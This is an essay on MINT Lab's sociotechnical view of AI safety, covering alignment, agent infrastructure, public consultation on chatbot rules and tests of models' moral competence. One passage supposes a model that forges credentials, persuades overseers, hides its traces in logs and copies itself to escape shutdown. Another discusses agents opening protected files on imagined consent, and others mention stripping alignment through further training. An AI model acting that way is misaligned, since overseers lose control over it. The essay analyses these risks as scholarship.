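# MINT Lab's sociotechnical approach to AI safety

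## The lab and its claim that safety depends on more than the model

The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab is a research group of philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers who study how AI systems ought to behave and how societies ought to govern them. The philosopher Seth Lazar launched it at the Australian National University (ANU) in April 2022 and later moved it to Johns Hopkins University. Its central claim about safety is that nobody can tell whether an AI system is safe by examining the model alone, because safety also depends on the institutions around the system, the incentives of the people who run it and the power they hold over others.

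Lazar came to AI from the ethics of war. The CV on the MINT Lab site lists an Oxford doctorate on war and associative duties, a book called *Sparing Civilians* (2016) and a series of papers on risk. In several of those papers, he asks how people should choose when outcomes are uncertain if they think some acts are wrong even when they would produce better outcomes. That training is useful in AI, where many questions concern the risks some people may impose on others.

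The move to Johns Hopkins probably happened in 2025 but later than January, the date given in the news log on the MINT Lab home page. Lazar's CV also has his professorship there starting in 2025. But Johns Hopkins University's profile page, *Seth Lazar*, lists a visiting post at Google DeepMind among the jobs he held before joining, and the lab's log dates that six-month visit to June 2025.

MINT Lab's *Research* page lists four areas from the ANU years. Under "AI and power", researchers asked whether anyone could justify the power that companies and governments exercise through opaque automated systems. Under "moral skill", they asked whether people who rely on such systems lose abilities they need to act well. "Ethics for AI agents" dealt with language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The fourth area was "sociotechnical AI safety".

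By November 2026 the list had shrunk to three. Normative competence, the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, continues the earlier interest in moral skill, but the lab now studies whether machines have it. "Governing agents" continues the work on agents and includes much of the safety agenda, since it covers the infrastructure and institutions that a safe economy of AI agents would need. "Post-AGI political philosophy" is about how people should live together once there is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what a person can do with a computer. The last two themes both include the earlier concern about power. Safety no longer has its own heading, although the lab held a retreat on sociotechnical AI safety as late as May 2025.

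### The argument

Most technical work on safety is called alignment. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding 2024), a report on a meeting that the lab co-hosted at Stanford, gives the usual definition of alignment as compatibility between human interests and the way an AI system functions. (By 2026 Lazar was using the word to mean that an agent responds appropriately to the reasons that apply to it.) When the lab took up the subject, the main technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers collect people's preferences among a model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict how far people would approve of any new output. Then they adjust the original model so that its outputs earn higher predicted approval. This procedure changes only the model, not who will use it or what they will use it for.

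Lazar made his case against stopping there in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a July 2023 article in *Science* written with Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lazar and Nelson observed that the major AI companies were said to be investing heavily in safety research even as they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce. Priorities were becoming fixed on a technical agenda that Lazar and Nelson thought inadequate to the critical questions. They concluded that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI, current or potential.

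A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives that determine how it is built and used. Sociotechnical AI safety studies AI risks and ways to reduce them across that whole system. The argument for this approach depends on two premises, and other writers have defended both at some length.

One premise is that whether a model does harm depends on who deploys it, for what purpose and under what checks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) illustrate this with phishing in *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email may mention an approaching project deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which is never shown to the model, so a developer could prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all. Narayanan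 and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology, where most of what a bioterrorist would ask is ordinary laboratory knowledge, and in disinformation, where a propagandist can take accurate summaries from a model and add misleading context afterwards.

They say the claim is mainly about misuse, applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and has exceptions such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is wrong to produce regardless of how it is used. The claim is also weaker for agents, because an agent that both writes the email and builds the page it links to has the context and could refuse. The attacker can split the job between two agents, but that takes more effort than a single prompt.

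The other premise is that deciding which risks are acceptable is a value judgement. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) examines a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs, and 40% of the members it wrongly matched were people of colour, a disproportionate share. The ACLU concluded that the tool was unsafe for police work. Amazon's researchers replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than Amazon recommends for such a serious task. More testing would not have settled the dispute, because the ACLU was asking what the public could tolerate, while Amazon was asking whether the product did what its customers had contracted for.

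If both premises hold, work on model behaviour alone cannot establish that a system is safe. In a hypothetical case, two offices buy the same agent to read and pay invoices. Each office receives 20 forged invoices a month, averaging $8,000, and the agent accepts one in ten of them.

The first office is in a hospital, where a finance officer must approve any payment above $5,000 and catches three forgeries in four. The bank can claw back half of what slips through, so the expected loss is $2,000 a month. The second office belongs to a firm that bought the agent to replace its accounts staff. The agent holds the bank credentials, transfers are final, and the one remaining manager earns a bonus for speed. The expected loss there is $16,000 a month, and it will grow because fraudsters notice which firms pay. Ten times the forgeries would mean $160,000. A laboratory test of the agent would give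 the same score for both offices. The figures also do not show whether the hospital's checks justify the delays they cause honest suppliers, some of whom may be short of cash.

The same calculation also supports work on the model. The loss is the product of how many forgeries arrive, how often the agent accepts them, how often the checks miss them and how much money is unrecoverable, so halving the agent's error rate would halve the loss at both offices. The premises therefore show that model-level work is insufficient, but not how much of the total effort it deserves. Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) argues similarly, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This position seems right, and it is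 more modest than the one suggested by the word "only" in the *Science* article.

### Work outside the model

Researchers who accepted the argument would, among other things, expect less of alignment. In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar (2023) credit RLHF with making chatbots fit for public use. Earlier models produced offensive stereotypes with little prompting, and Meta had to withdraw its Galactica model within days of its release, a couple of weeks before ChatGPT came out. RLHF largely solved that problem for ordinary users who meant no harm.

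Determined attackers can get around alignment. A government can train its own model, and a scammer with a small budget can pay someone to remove an open model's alignment through further training. Research at the time suggested that this worked on closed models too. Narayanan and colleagues therefore want defenders to assume that unaligned models exist and to protect the places where attackers use the outputs, such as social media for disinformation and software codebases for hacking. Casual wrongdoers, such as a teenager generating abusive messages, fall in between. They use products and do not modify models, so the company can scan for known tricks, monitor logs and close accounts as well as using alignment.

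This argument is persuasive about scams, which do not need the best model. It is less persuasive about attacks that only the most advanced models make possible. If those models are closed and hard to tamper with, a refusal may give defenders months to prepare. The division into accidental and intentional harm also fits chatbots better than agents. An agent acting on a user's behalf may do damage the user did not want. That is an accident by any normal standard, but Narayanan and colleagues themselves doubt that a narrowly technical approach is enough in such cases.

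The lab's fullest proposal for agents is *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which Lazar co-wrote with researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere. It defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that shape how agents interact with the world. The paper compares this infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which improve safety by changing the road, whereas driver training changes the driver. It uses "system-level" for changes to the AI system itself, such as further training, which is nearly the opposite of the term's meaning in sociotechnical work.

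They give infrastructure three functions. Attribution ties an agent to a person or company who can answer for it, and lets others check certified facts about it, such as which tools it can use. Infrastructure for interaction includes separate channels for agent traffic, which a service could shut if malicious code were spreading between agents. It also includes "oversight layers", which flag doubtful actions and let someone step in. Response covers incident reports and rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions. The invented hospital has an oversight layer and a partial rollback, while the firm has neither.

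Chan and colleagues acknowledge that infrastructure can fail, and give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which sold privacy certificates to websites, often without carrying out the checks it advertised. A 2009 study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Oversight layers fail if people click through the warnings. Rollbacks may make developers and users careless, since somebody else bears the consequences of the mistake, and they cannot undo a physical injury. A company that profits from its agents' purchases also has little reason to help users restrain them. Infrastructure therefore needs supporting institutions of its own. Chan and colleagues exclude diffuse effects such as mass unemployment from their scope.

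Anyone choosing among such measures needs a way of finding out where a particular system is weak. Shalaleh Rismani of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, presented one at the Stanford workshop. It is System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard method from safety engineering, and it did not originate with the lab. As Valenzuela and Harding summarise it, the analyst goes through these steps:

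1. Identify the losses and harms to avoid, and look at how the systems involved interact.
2. Draw up the control structure: who or what directs whom.
3. Identify unsafe control actions.
4. Work out the scenarios in which those actions would lead to a loss.

In the invented firm, the losses are paying fraudsters and failing to pay honest suppliers. The manager directs the agent and the agent directs the bank. One unsafe control action is releasing a payment when a supplier's bank details have changed and nobody has confirmed the change. In the loss scenario, the manager approves payments without reading them because the manager's bonus rewards doing so. An analyst who tested only the agent would have had no reason to ask about the bonus.

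STPA assumes that the analyst already knows which losses count, so it can hide the ones nobody thought of. It also assumes that someone has a degree of control over the system. It works poorly for chatbots, whose inputs and outputs are almost unlimited, and Rismani suggested that a security framework usually suits deliberate attacks better.

### A model that can get around its institutions

That last assumption points to the hardest case for the lab's claim. Suppose a model is capable enough to forge its credentials, persuade the finance officer, hide its traces in the log and copy itself before anyone shuts the channel. Every check in the hospital fails. In the product above, the share of bad actions that the checks miss rises to one, nothing is recoverable, and only the rate at which the model attempts harm still limits the loss. Safety would then seem to be almost entirely a property of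 the model.

Narayanan and colleagues address this possibility in a note. They see no reason to expect a rogue AI ever to be more capable than people using AI to do harm. They argue that society will have to prepare for well-resourced malicious users long before it faces a hypothetical rogue system, and that since alignment offers no protection against those users, whether it would protect against the rogue system is "moot". This is a good reason to build defences that do not rely on alignment, but it dismisses alignment too quickly. The two threats may need different defences, since a rogue model running inside its developer's own network might have access that no outside criminal could get. The argument also assumes that malicious users will become a serious threat long before rogue systems do, and Narayanan and colleagues offer little support for that assumption.

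A better reply concedes that checks after deployment may fail and looks at what happens before. Institutions and incentives determine whether such a model is trained, what evidence of its alignment is accepted as good enough, who examines that evidence, whether the examiner can say no, and what a rival company does in the meantime. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, reaches a similar view from inside the technical field. Critch (2024) argues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that no area of research, including technical alignment, is so reliably beneficial that its practitioners can stop worrying about corporate ethics or geopolitics.

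The reply preserves the claim that safety depends on more than the model, but it shifts the emphasis from defending social media and codebases, the focus of the 2023 essay, to controlling development. It also makes technical alignment indispensable, because an institution that demands proof of alignment needs someone who can supply it. If no one can, the institution's only safe decision is to refuse.

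### Neighbouring programmes and the breadth of "AI safety"

Dobbe and colleagues took this approach in work published before the lab existed, and they credit scholars of science and technology with having understood for four decades that technologies are political. They focus on the development process. During design, training and deployment, developers face choices between values that no common scale can rank, and Dobbe and colleagues want the people affected to have channels for dissent before those choices become hard to change. Lazar and his colleagues share the premise about values but start from political philosophy, asking when anyone may rightly exercise power through a machine, and they have concentrated on AI agents.

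A separate programme with a similar name came out of a 2023 workshop in Berkeley. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, cite Lazar and Nelson, but Lazar is not among the 14 authors. They offer 15 proposals on governing AI, understanding it and improving its social effects. Any technical laboratory could take up several of these, such as making models' inner workings easier to interpret and evaluating the reward models used in RLHF. They left out ideas that involved no novel research, giving as examples creating new public institutions and changing corporate structure. Redesigning institutions is now among the MINT Lab's main stated aims. Curtis and colleagues also acknowledge that their group lacked expertise in social justice, legal theory and international governance.

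These differences reflect a disagreement about what "AI safety" should cover. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition, under which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. Bias and breaches of privacy then count as safety problems alongside bioterrorism. They reject two narrower definitions, one that restricts the field to catastrophic risks from future systems and another that treats it as a branch of safety engineering.

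Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, its training data, and that a definition of AI safety that separates the two obscures the shared cause. They also argue that if the field covers every harm, funders can judge each project by how much harm it would prevent, without automatically giving priority to catastrophe. They suspect that work on catastrophic risk would not rank highest by that measure. They conclude that AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

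The practical argument is weaker than it looks. It assumes that research communities pick projects according to the definition they adopt, so a community that picks whatever reduces harm most will naturally reduce harm more than the others. Real fields also need shared methods and a manageable literature, and a field that covers everything from toxic text to autonomous weapons may struggle to rank its problems. A funder who believes that one kind of harm is neglected and irreversible might reasonably want specialists in it.

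Even this broad definition leaves out much of the MINT Lab's work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about power and legitimacy, for which they cite Lazar, do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. The exclusion is hardly hostile, since Lazar gave them detailed comments on a draft and Harding is an affiliate of the lab. But the questions they leave out are hard to express in terms of safety. For example, a welfare agency might use a system that makes fewer mistakes than its old caseworkers and leaves every claimant better off, while nobody outside the agency can question the rules it applies. That system could be perfectly safe on their definition, and claimants would still be entitled to ask who gave it authority over them.

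## Whose values AI should follow, and who may decide

A landlord uses an AI agent to handle tenants' repair requests. The agent reads messages, checks leases, books plumbers and can spend up to a fixed sum each month. Asking whom this agent should be aligned to could mean asking whose interests count, and so whether the agent should give weight to the tenants and the plumbers as well as the landlord. It could also mean asking who has the authority to set the agent's rules, which the landlord, the company that trained the model and the legislature might all claim. Or it could mean asking which reasons apply to the agent itself when a tenant reports a smell of gas and the month's money has run out.

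Each question can have a different answer. The tenants' interests may count in full even though they have no right to write the agent's instructions, just as a child's interests count in a custody case that a judge decides. A legislature may have the right to make a rule about repairs and still make a bad one. Even good rules made by the right people will not cover every message, so the agent will sometimes have to work out what matters.

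### Alignment as a response to reasons

Lazar now defines alignment as an agent responding appropriately to the reasons that apply to it. The definition comes from his essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), and he applies it to people, chatbots and any future general intelligence. A reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action. For example, the smell of gas is a reason to call an engineer, and a spending limit is a reason not to.

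Many developers use "alignment" more narrowly to mean that a system does what its user intends. If the landlord tells the agent to stall repairs until the tenants on cheap old leases give up and leave, an agent that does so skilfully is aligned in this sense. On Lazar's definition, the instruction is one reason among several, and the tenants' claim to a habitable home can outweigh it.

Another common approach is to collect the preferences of everyone affected and pick the option with the most support. If 30 of 40 tenants would rather have new lobby lights than a working lift, this approach picks the lights, even if one of the other ten uses a wheelchair. Under Lazar's definition, that tenant's need can count for more than one vote.

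An agent's reasons may also differ from those of a human in the same job. *Frontier AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2024) calls the assumption that the same norms apply to both the "mimetic fallacy", a phrase from Lazar's collaborator Claire Benn. Lazar told ChatGPT to act as an assistance robot near a woman leaving a supermarket with several bags and a small child. It favoured carrying the bags over offering to hold the child's hand because holding hands is intimate, which might not have been a reason for a family friend to hold back.

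The definition is so broad that hardly anyone has to reject it. Even a developer who thinks that an agent's only reasons come from its user can accept it. Lazar admits that rival accounts fit inside his and differ mostly over which reasons apply or what response is appropriate. The definition is still useful, because a developer who accepts it must defend the claim that tenants give the agent no reasons. It does not settle who may decide if the developer and the tenants disagree.

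### What Lazar objected to in 2024

Authority was already a large part of Lazar's criticism of constitutional AI in *Frontier AI Ethics*. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed for its model Claude, is a variant of RLHF in which a model, rather than a person, rates possible outputs against a written list of principles, the "constitution". Claude learned those principles one at a time, and nobody explicitly trained it to make trade-offs between them. Lazar argued that steering a model is a way of governing the people who use it, and that this power is on the face of it illegitimate if it depends on trade-offs that nobody can inspect or control.

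Lazar also had technical objections. Further training can easily remove alignment, and this worried him more for agents because more would be at stake. The methods also seemed to him better suited to chatbots than to agents. A rater who reads a chatbot's answer is judging what the developer wants to improve, but an agent also acts in the world, and Lazar saw no guarantee that rating text would improve an agent's actions.

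Some of this criticism is out of date, because Anthropic has since replaced the original list, which Lazar now calls "a bit silly", with a much longer document. He suspects that this approach was integral to the company's success with coding agents. The objection about authority still applies, because a company writes the new document too.

### How leaving people out can harm them

A result in technical AI safety suggests that people whom a system ignores may end up worse off, rather than merely missing its benefits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one feature eventually means lowering another, and the robot keeps lowering the omitted features to raise the others. If this process settles down, every omitted feature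 ends at its lowest possible value. In that case, the person can end up arbitrarily badly off if, roughly, further increases in any feature become less valuable or require more resources, and some omitted feature can fall far enough.

At the 2023 Stanford workshop, Hadfield-Menell reinterpreted the proof by replacing the one person with a group whose members each care about something different. As Valenzuela and Harding reconstruct the argument, the system eventually makes anyone it leaves out worse off.

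A hypothetical town has an online noticeboard with 100 slots a day. Four groups of residents each want one kind of post. A group's benefit is the square root of the number of slots it gets, so each extra slot is worth less than the last. (This is the budget from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content recommender, restated in slots.) The board starts full of school and council notices. Its owner then installs a system that learns only from sports fans and shoppers, whose clicks bring in advertising money.

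| Stage | Sports: slots (benefit) | Shopping: slots (benefit) | Schools: slots (benefit) | Council: slots (benefit) | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 49 (7) | 49 (7) | 16 |
| Part-way | 25 (5) | 25 (5) | 25 (5) | 25 (5) | 20 |
| End | 50 (7.1) | 50 (7.1) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 14.1 |

The total rises before it falls, so an owner who checked it early would think the system was a success. The parents and the readers of council notices lose from the first day and end up with nothing. Their outcomes can't fall below zero here, but something like trust between neighbours can, since it can turn into a feud.

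Some of the workshop audience doubted how well the model fits real systems, because it treats people's concerns as independent. If sports fans who have children also click on school notices, the system will keep some of those notices, which protects other parents. But dependence between concerns can also make exclusion worse. If shoppers like to click on gossip about council tenants, the system will harm those tenants however many slots there are. The result is therefore a reason to check each system for this kind of harm, not proof that every system causes it.

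Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss can be avoided if the person can revise the robot's goal at regular intervals and the robot does not waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. For the noticeboard, that suggests giving parents an ongoing way to change what the system counts, since a single survey before launch would not be enough. The mathematics does not specify who should hold this power, so a well-informed dictator who measured everybody's concerns accurately would meet its conditions.

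### Two attempts to consult more people

Speakers at the workshop presented two projects from outside the lab that widened participation. In one of them, *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Google DeepMind held eight focus groups by video with 44 people from four historically marginalised groups in the United States: women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asians. The researchers asked experts on hate speech to list themes that mattered to each group, then had one chatbot probe another to produce sample conversations, keeping ambiguous samples and avoiding very toxic ones. Participants rated the chatbot's answers for appropriateness, discussed them for 90 minutes and rated them again. Two researchers turned the comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the wording was faithful.

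In one sample, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that five years in industry mean the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant objected to discouraging someone "right off the bat". Another wanted the chatbot to admit that it could not judge the case.

The researchers compared the 38 rules with developers' rules for Claude, Google DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. By their classification, impartiality made up 21% of the STELA rules, 4% of Sparrow's and none of the other two sets. Preventing harm made up 11% of the STELA rules and 30% or more of each developer's. Only the developers' rules mentioned human rights such as privacy. The study's design probably explains some of that gap, since the samples concerned offensive speech and participants did not propose rules themselves. Bergman and colleagues did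 not train a model on the rules, and they say it remains to be seen whether community rules reduce harm better than developers' rules do.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, did train one in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography. Participants proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they thought irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

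To choose among these, the researchers used software that sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. For each statement, it then multiplied the estimated rate of agreement in one group by the rate in the other. The researchers kept statements that scored about 0.72 or more, a threshold that gave the public's constitution as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own. Suppose the larger group contains 65% of participants, and a statement is supported by 95% of that group and 60% of the smaller one. Overall support is 83%, but the score is only 0.57, so the statement fails.

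*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to call the process "a kind of rule by the majority". The method protects a minority that votes as a bloc, but not one scattered across both groups, because a statement that a tenth of each group rejects still scores 0.81.

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. Valenzuela and Harding describe the differences in bias as relatively small.

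These results describe how the model behaves but don't establish whether anyone had the authority to set its rules. At the workshop, audience members questioned how far STELA could make its rules legitimate when a leading AI developer had run the study and its researchers had written the rules. The same concern largely applies to Collective Constitutional AI, whose organisers chose the population, supplied 21 opening statements and decided which proposals were in scope. They excluded a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not do that. An agent with an email account can report such activity, so the public might now want a say in whether it should.

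Huang and colleagues partly answer this by noting that every participant had an equal chance to speak and vote. That makes the consultation fair, but it gives participants no power over a company that ignores the result. Someone at the workshop also noted that citizens engage with a real constitution in many ways, including lawsuits and civil disobedience. Participants in these projects had no comparable options. Both projects provide better evidence about interests that developers had missed than about who should have the final say.

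### Why a model should not settle the vote

Consulting a whole country produces more text than officials can read, so they may be tempted to let a language model work out what the public wants. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) reviewed experiments in which models summarised opinions, drafted consensus statements, stood in for individual voters or moderated discussions. They judged these uses against six democratic values: equal standing, public control over those in power, participation, compromise, the chance to change one another's minds, and better decisions.

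Their strongest argument is that a majority vote, with protection for basic rights and persistent minorities, gives losers a better reason to accept defeat than an AI's synthesis of opinions does. In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote new policy statements from participants' opinions, and 84% of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". But people who lose to such a synthesis cannot inspect the procedure, probably cannot reproduce it, and may suspect bias or tampering, whereas people who lose an ordinary vote can see how the votes produced the result. Models that vote on people's behalf have a further fault, because citizens who delegate politics to them never have to face their opponents, so neither side gets the chance to persuade the other.

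Lazar and Manuali would rather use models in the informal public sphere, where people find information, argue and hold leaders to account. Models could rank social media feeds in ways that discourage extremism, translate for citizens who struggle with the national language, or explain government services. Some weaknesses they report, such as poor summaries of long documents, apply to older models, but the argument about losers does not depend on those weaknesses.

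The distinction between formal and informal is harder to defend, and Lazar and Manuali concede that there is no sharp boundary. A model that ranks political news for millions of readers may influence an election, and those readers cannot inspect it either.

They also see little harm in using models to help the public design chatbots, because less is at stake than when a state uses force. This is hard to reconcile with Lazar's claim in *Frontier AI Ethics* that steering a model governs its users. The stakes may have been low for chatbots, but they rise once agents handle people's housing or benefits.

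### Acting without a vote

Voting is in any case too slow for the landlord's agent, which may face dozens of small conflicts of interest a day. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, offer a procedure for such cases. Lazar is one of the 12 authors. Contractualists hold that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. "Resource rational" means that the agent spends only as much effort on finding those terms as the case deserves. The procedure goes roughly like this:

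1. Take as the ideal the agreement that everyone affected would reach with full information and unlimited time, on terms that leave each of them better off than having no deal.
2. Consider cheaper substitutes, such as simulating the negotiation, imagining what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or applying a rule that sums up earlier agreements.
3. Estimate what each substitute would cost and how close to the ideal it would get.
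4. Apply a rule if the case is ordinary or little is at stake, and simulate the negotiation if the case is unusual and the stakes are higher.
5. Revise the rule when the facts that supported it change.

Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 pm. The rule stands in for a deal that neighbours might reach if they could negotiate every evening, and it takes almost no effort to apply. On New Year's Eve, a host invites every affected neighbour to a late party, and they all consent to it. The rule no longer matches their agreement, so an agent that knew about their consent could justify an exception.

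In the mathematical version, the agent scores an arrangement by multiplying everyone's gains and then subtracting a penalty for the effort of finding it. If three people gain 4 each, the product is 64. If two gain 10 and the third gains nothing, the product is zero, although the sum is larger. Multiplication therefore penalises deals that leave somebody with no gain, but only if the agent has included that person in the calculation. Bargaining power is also a problem, because the agent measures gains against what each person would have without a deal, so a tenant with nowhere else to live "gains" from almost any lease. Levine and colleagues say that much of their account would survive a different standard, such as terms that nobody could reasonably reject.

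They tested the idea on four models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face. Models that followed rules generated little text and did badly on the hard cases. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but generated the most text. Models that first chose between the two methods fell in between.

This shows that models can follow the procedure, but it is weak evidence that the procedure gives good answers, because the researchers themselves labelled the answers according to mutual benefit and the negotiation prompt told models to look for mutual benefit. In every hard case, the answer labelled right was to break a rule. In one type of case, an agent must decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when it cannot contact the collaborator. Unlike the party host's neighbours, the collaborator has not consented. An agent that may act on imagined consent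 will sometimes be wrong about what the file's owner would agree to, and the owner has no chance to refuse.

The method also assumes that people can reach agreement, which may not be true on questions such as assisted dying. The American political philosopher John Rawls held that people who reason well in a free society will still disagree about deep moral questions, a condition he called reasonable pluralism. Following Rawls, Lazar and his colleagues assess whether a model's answer to a moral dilemma is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range, rather than whether it matches an objectively right answer. They call an answer that meets both conditions reasonable.

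This standard suits advice, where two chatbots can give a daughter different but equally reasonable answers about moving her father into a care home. It helps less when one decision binds everybody. The landlord has one budget for the lift and the lights, and reasonable tenants disagree about how to spend it. The standard can exclude the worst options, but somebody still needs the authority to choose among the rest.

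### One moral ideal or public reason

Lazar himself is unsure whether reasonableness is a high enough standard for much more powerful systems. Some reasonable views are what he calls "suberogatory", meaning permissible but unpleasant. His example is a libertarian whose whole morality rests on selfish non-interference. Such a person is tolerable as a neighbour, but a superintelligence with the same outlook might be able to end a famine and see no reason to do so.

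Developers could instead create what Lazar calls a "loving machine god", a superintelligence built around one demanding ideal of moral truth. It would not be selfish, but he thinks it should terrify anyone who does not share its ideal. He proposes treating a superintelligence like the state, the only other entity he considers comparably powerful. Liberals want the state's power to be limited, and they do not want it to enforce one complete philosophy of life. They also want it to justify its actions in terms that the people subject to it could not reasonably reject. Lazar favours a superintelligence that works under something like this requirement, which is known as public reason.

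Public reason would rule out allowing the famine, since starving people could reasonably reject a policy of leaving them to die. It might not rule out a superintelligence that was merely ungenerous. The comparison with the state is also incomplete, because citizens of a liberal democracy can vote their government out and courts can overrule it. A superintelligence might be impossible to remove even if it gave excellent public reasons for everything it did.

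Someone must also decide which views are reasonable, and Lazar's essay does not specify who. If "socially acceptable" means acceptable to a society as it stands, the standard includes that society's prejudices, and many societies once accepted slavery. A follower of Rawls can reply that reasonableness is itself a moral standard. Reasonable people offer others fair terms and keep to them if others do, which rules out slavery. But someone has to apply that standard to much less clear cases, and whoever does so controls which moral views an AI system may act on. At present that is usually the developer. Judges in a constitutional democracy do a similar job, but they publish their reasons, higher courts hear appeals, and legislators can change much of the law they apply. A developer who sets the range of permitted views for a model with hundreds of millions of users faces few such checks unless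 a government imposes them.

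## Testing whether models recognise and weigh moral reasons

An AI system can comply with limits on which moral views it may act on only if it can tell what matters in the case in front of it, whoever sets those limits. MINT Lab calls this ability normative competence. Its published research plan for 2026 to 2028 devotes 70% of the lab's effort to normative competence, 20% to governing agents and 10% to post-AGI political philosophy. This emphasis looks odd because the lab had criticised others for concentrating on models.

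Lazar explains that a general-purpose agent will meet too many situations for anyone to write a rule for each, and that the rules developers do write will be incomplete and open to interpretation. People could review every action, but then the agent would save them little work. Either the agent or an automated safeguard outside it therefore has to interpret the rules. Suppose a company uses a second model to read its sales agent's emails and block the manipulative ones. "Only two left at this price" may be useful information for one customer and unfair pressure on another who is confused and frightened. The second model needs normative competence to tell the difference. As models take over more of the checking, their competence becomes part of the institutions around a system.

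The argument covers fewer safeguards than Lazar suggests. A spending cap, a blocked internet connection or a one-day delay on transfers needs no moral judgement while it operates, although somebody had to use judgement in setting it up. Lazar accepts that restricting agents would reduce the need for interpretation, but he thinks it would remove much of their value and become harder as they grow more capable. The case for the 70% therefore depends partly on how much freedom people want agents to have.

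### The parts of competence

Lazar distinguishes analytical competence (knowing which actions the reasons support) from practical competence (being disposed to take those actions). Someone may know exactly why they owe an apology but never make it, or apologise at once without being able to explain why. The lab has so far worked mostly on analytical competence.

Analytical competence can be local, which concerns a single case, or global, which concerns how judgements about many cases fit together. Imagine an agent that assigns drivers to shifts at a haulage firm. A driver sends a long email asking for extra work and mentions in passing that he has slept three hours a night since his baby was born. Local competence has three parts:

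- **Sensitivity** is noticing that the lack of sleep matters.
- **Grounding** is connecting it to a reason, namely that a tired driver may kill someone.
- **Justification** is weighing that danger against the driver's need for money and reaching a sensible conclusion, such as offering him paid work in the depot.

Global competence also has three parts. An agent is consistent if it gives the same answer to the same email each time, and robust if its answer doesn't change when the driver adds a remark about football. It is coherent if its answers to different cases make sense together. It would be incoherent to keep this driver off the road but give a lorry to a colleague who has slept for two hours, unless something else distinguishes them.

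### Noticing what matters

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with twelve short moral cases, on six models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For every case, models and people listed the morally relevant features, ranked their importance, explained why each mattered, reached an overall judgement and said what further information would help. Nearly 600 judges per experiment then compared pairs of answers without knowing which came from a model. The researchers had picked the best of several human answers to each case, so the models were compared with better answers than an average person would give.

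The first experiment used published cases. No model did significantly worse than the lay respondents on any of the five tasks, and four models did significantly better at identifying relevant features. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote new cases that avoided morally loaded words and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. On these cases, three of the six models did significantly worse than the lay respondents at identifying relevant features. The weakest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an estimated chance of about 41% of winning a comparison with the lay answer.

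Irrelevant detail may not explain the whole drop. The published cases could have been in the models' training data, and the new ones also lacked the loaded words that had signalled what was at stake. The experiment also doesn't support Lazar's later summary that models beat philosophers at this task. Philosophers took part only in the second experiment, where they did about as well as lay respondents, and no model was significantly better than the lay respondents at identifying features.

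A follow-up, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), used 1,000 cases and eight newer models. It found that distractions changed how many features the models listed but had little effect on their content. The method measures stability, so a model that overlooked the same thing every time would pass.

One distraction was a short emotional story placed before the case, taken from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026). That paper found that such material can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%. Both findings could be right, because an emotional story might change how much weight a model gives the relevant features without changing which features it lists.

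### Models as examiners

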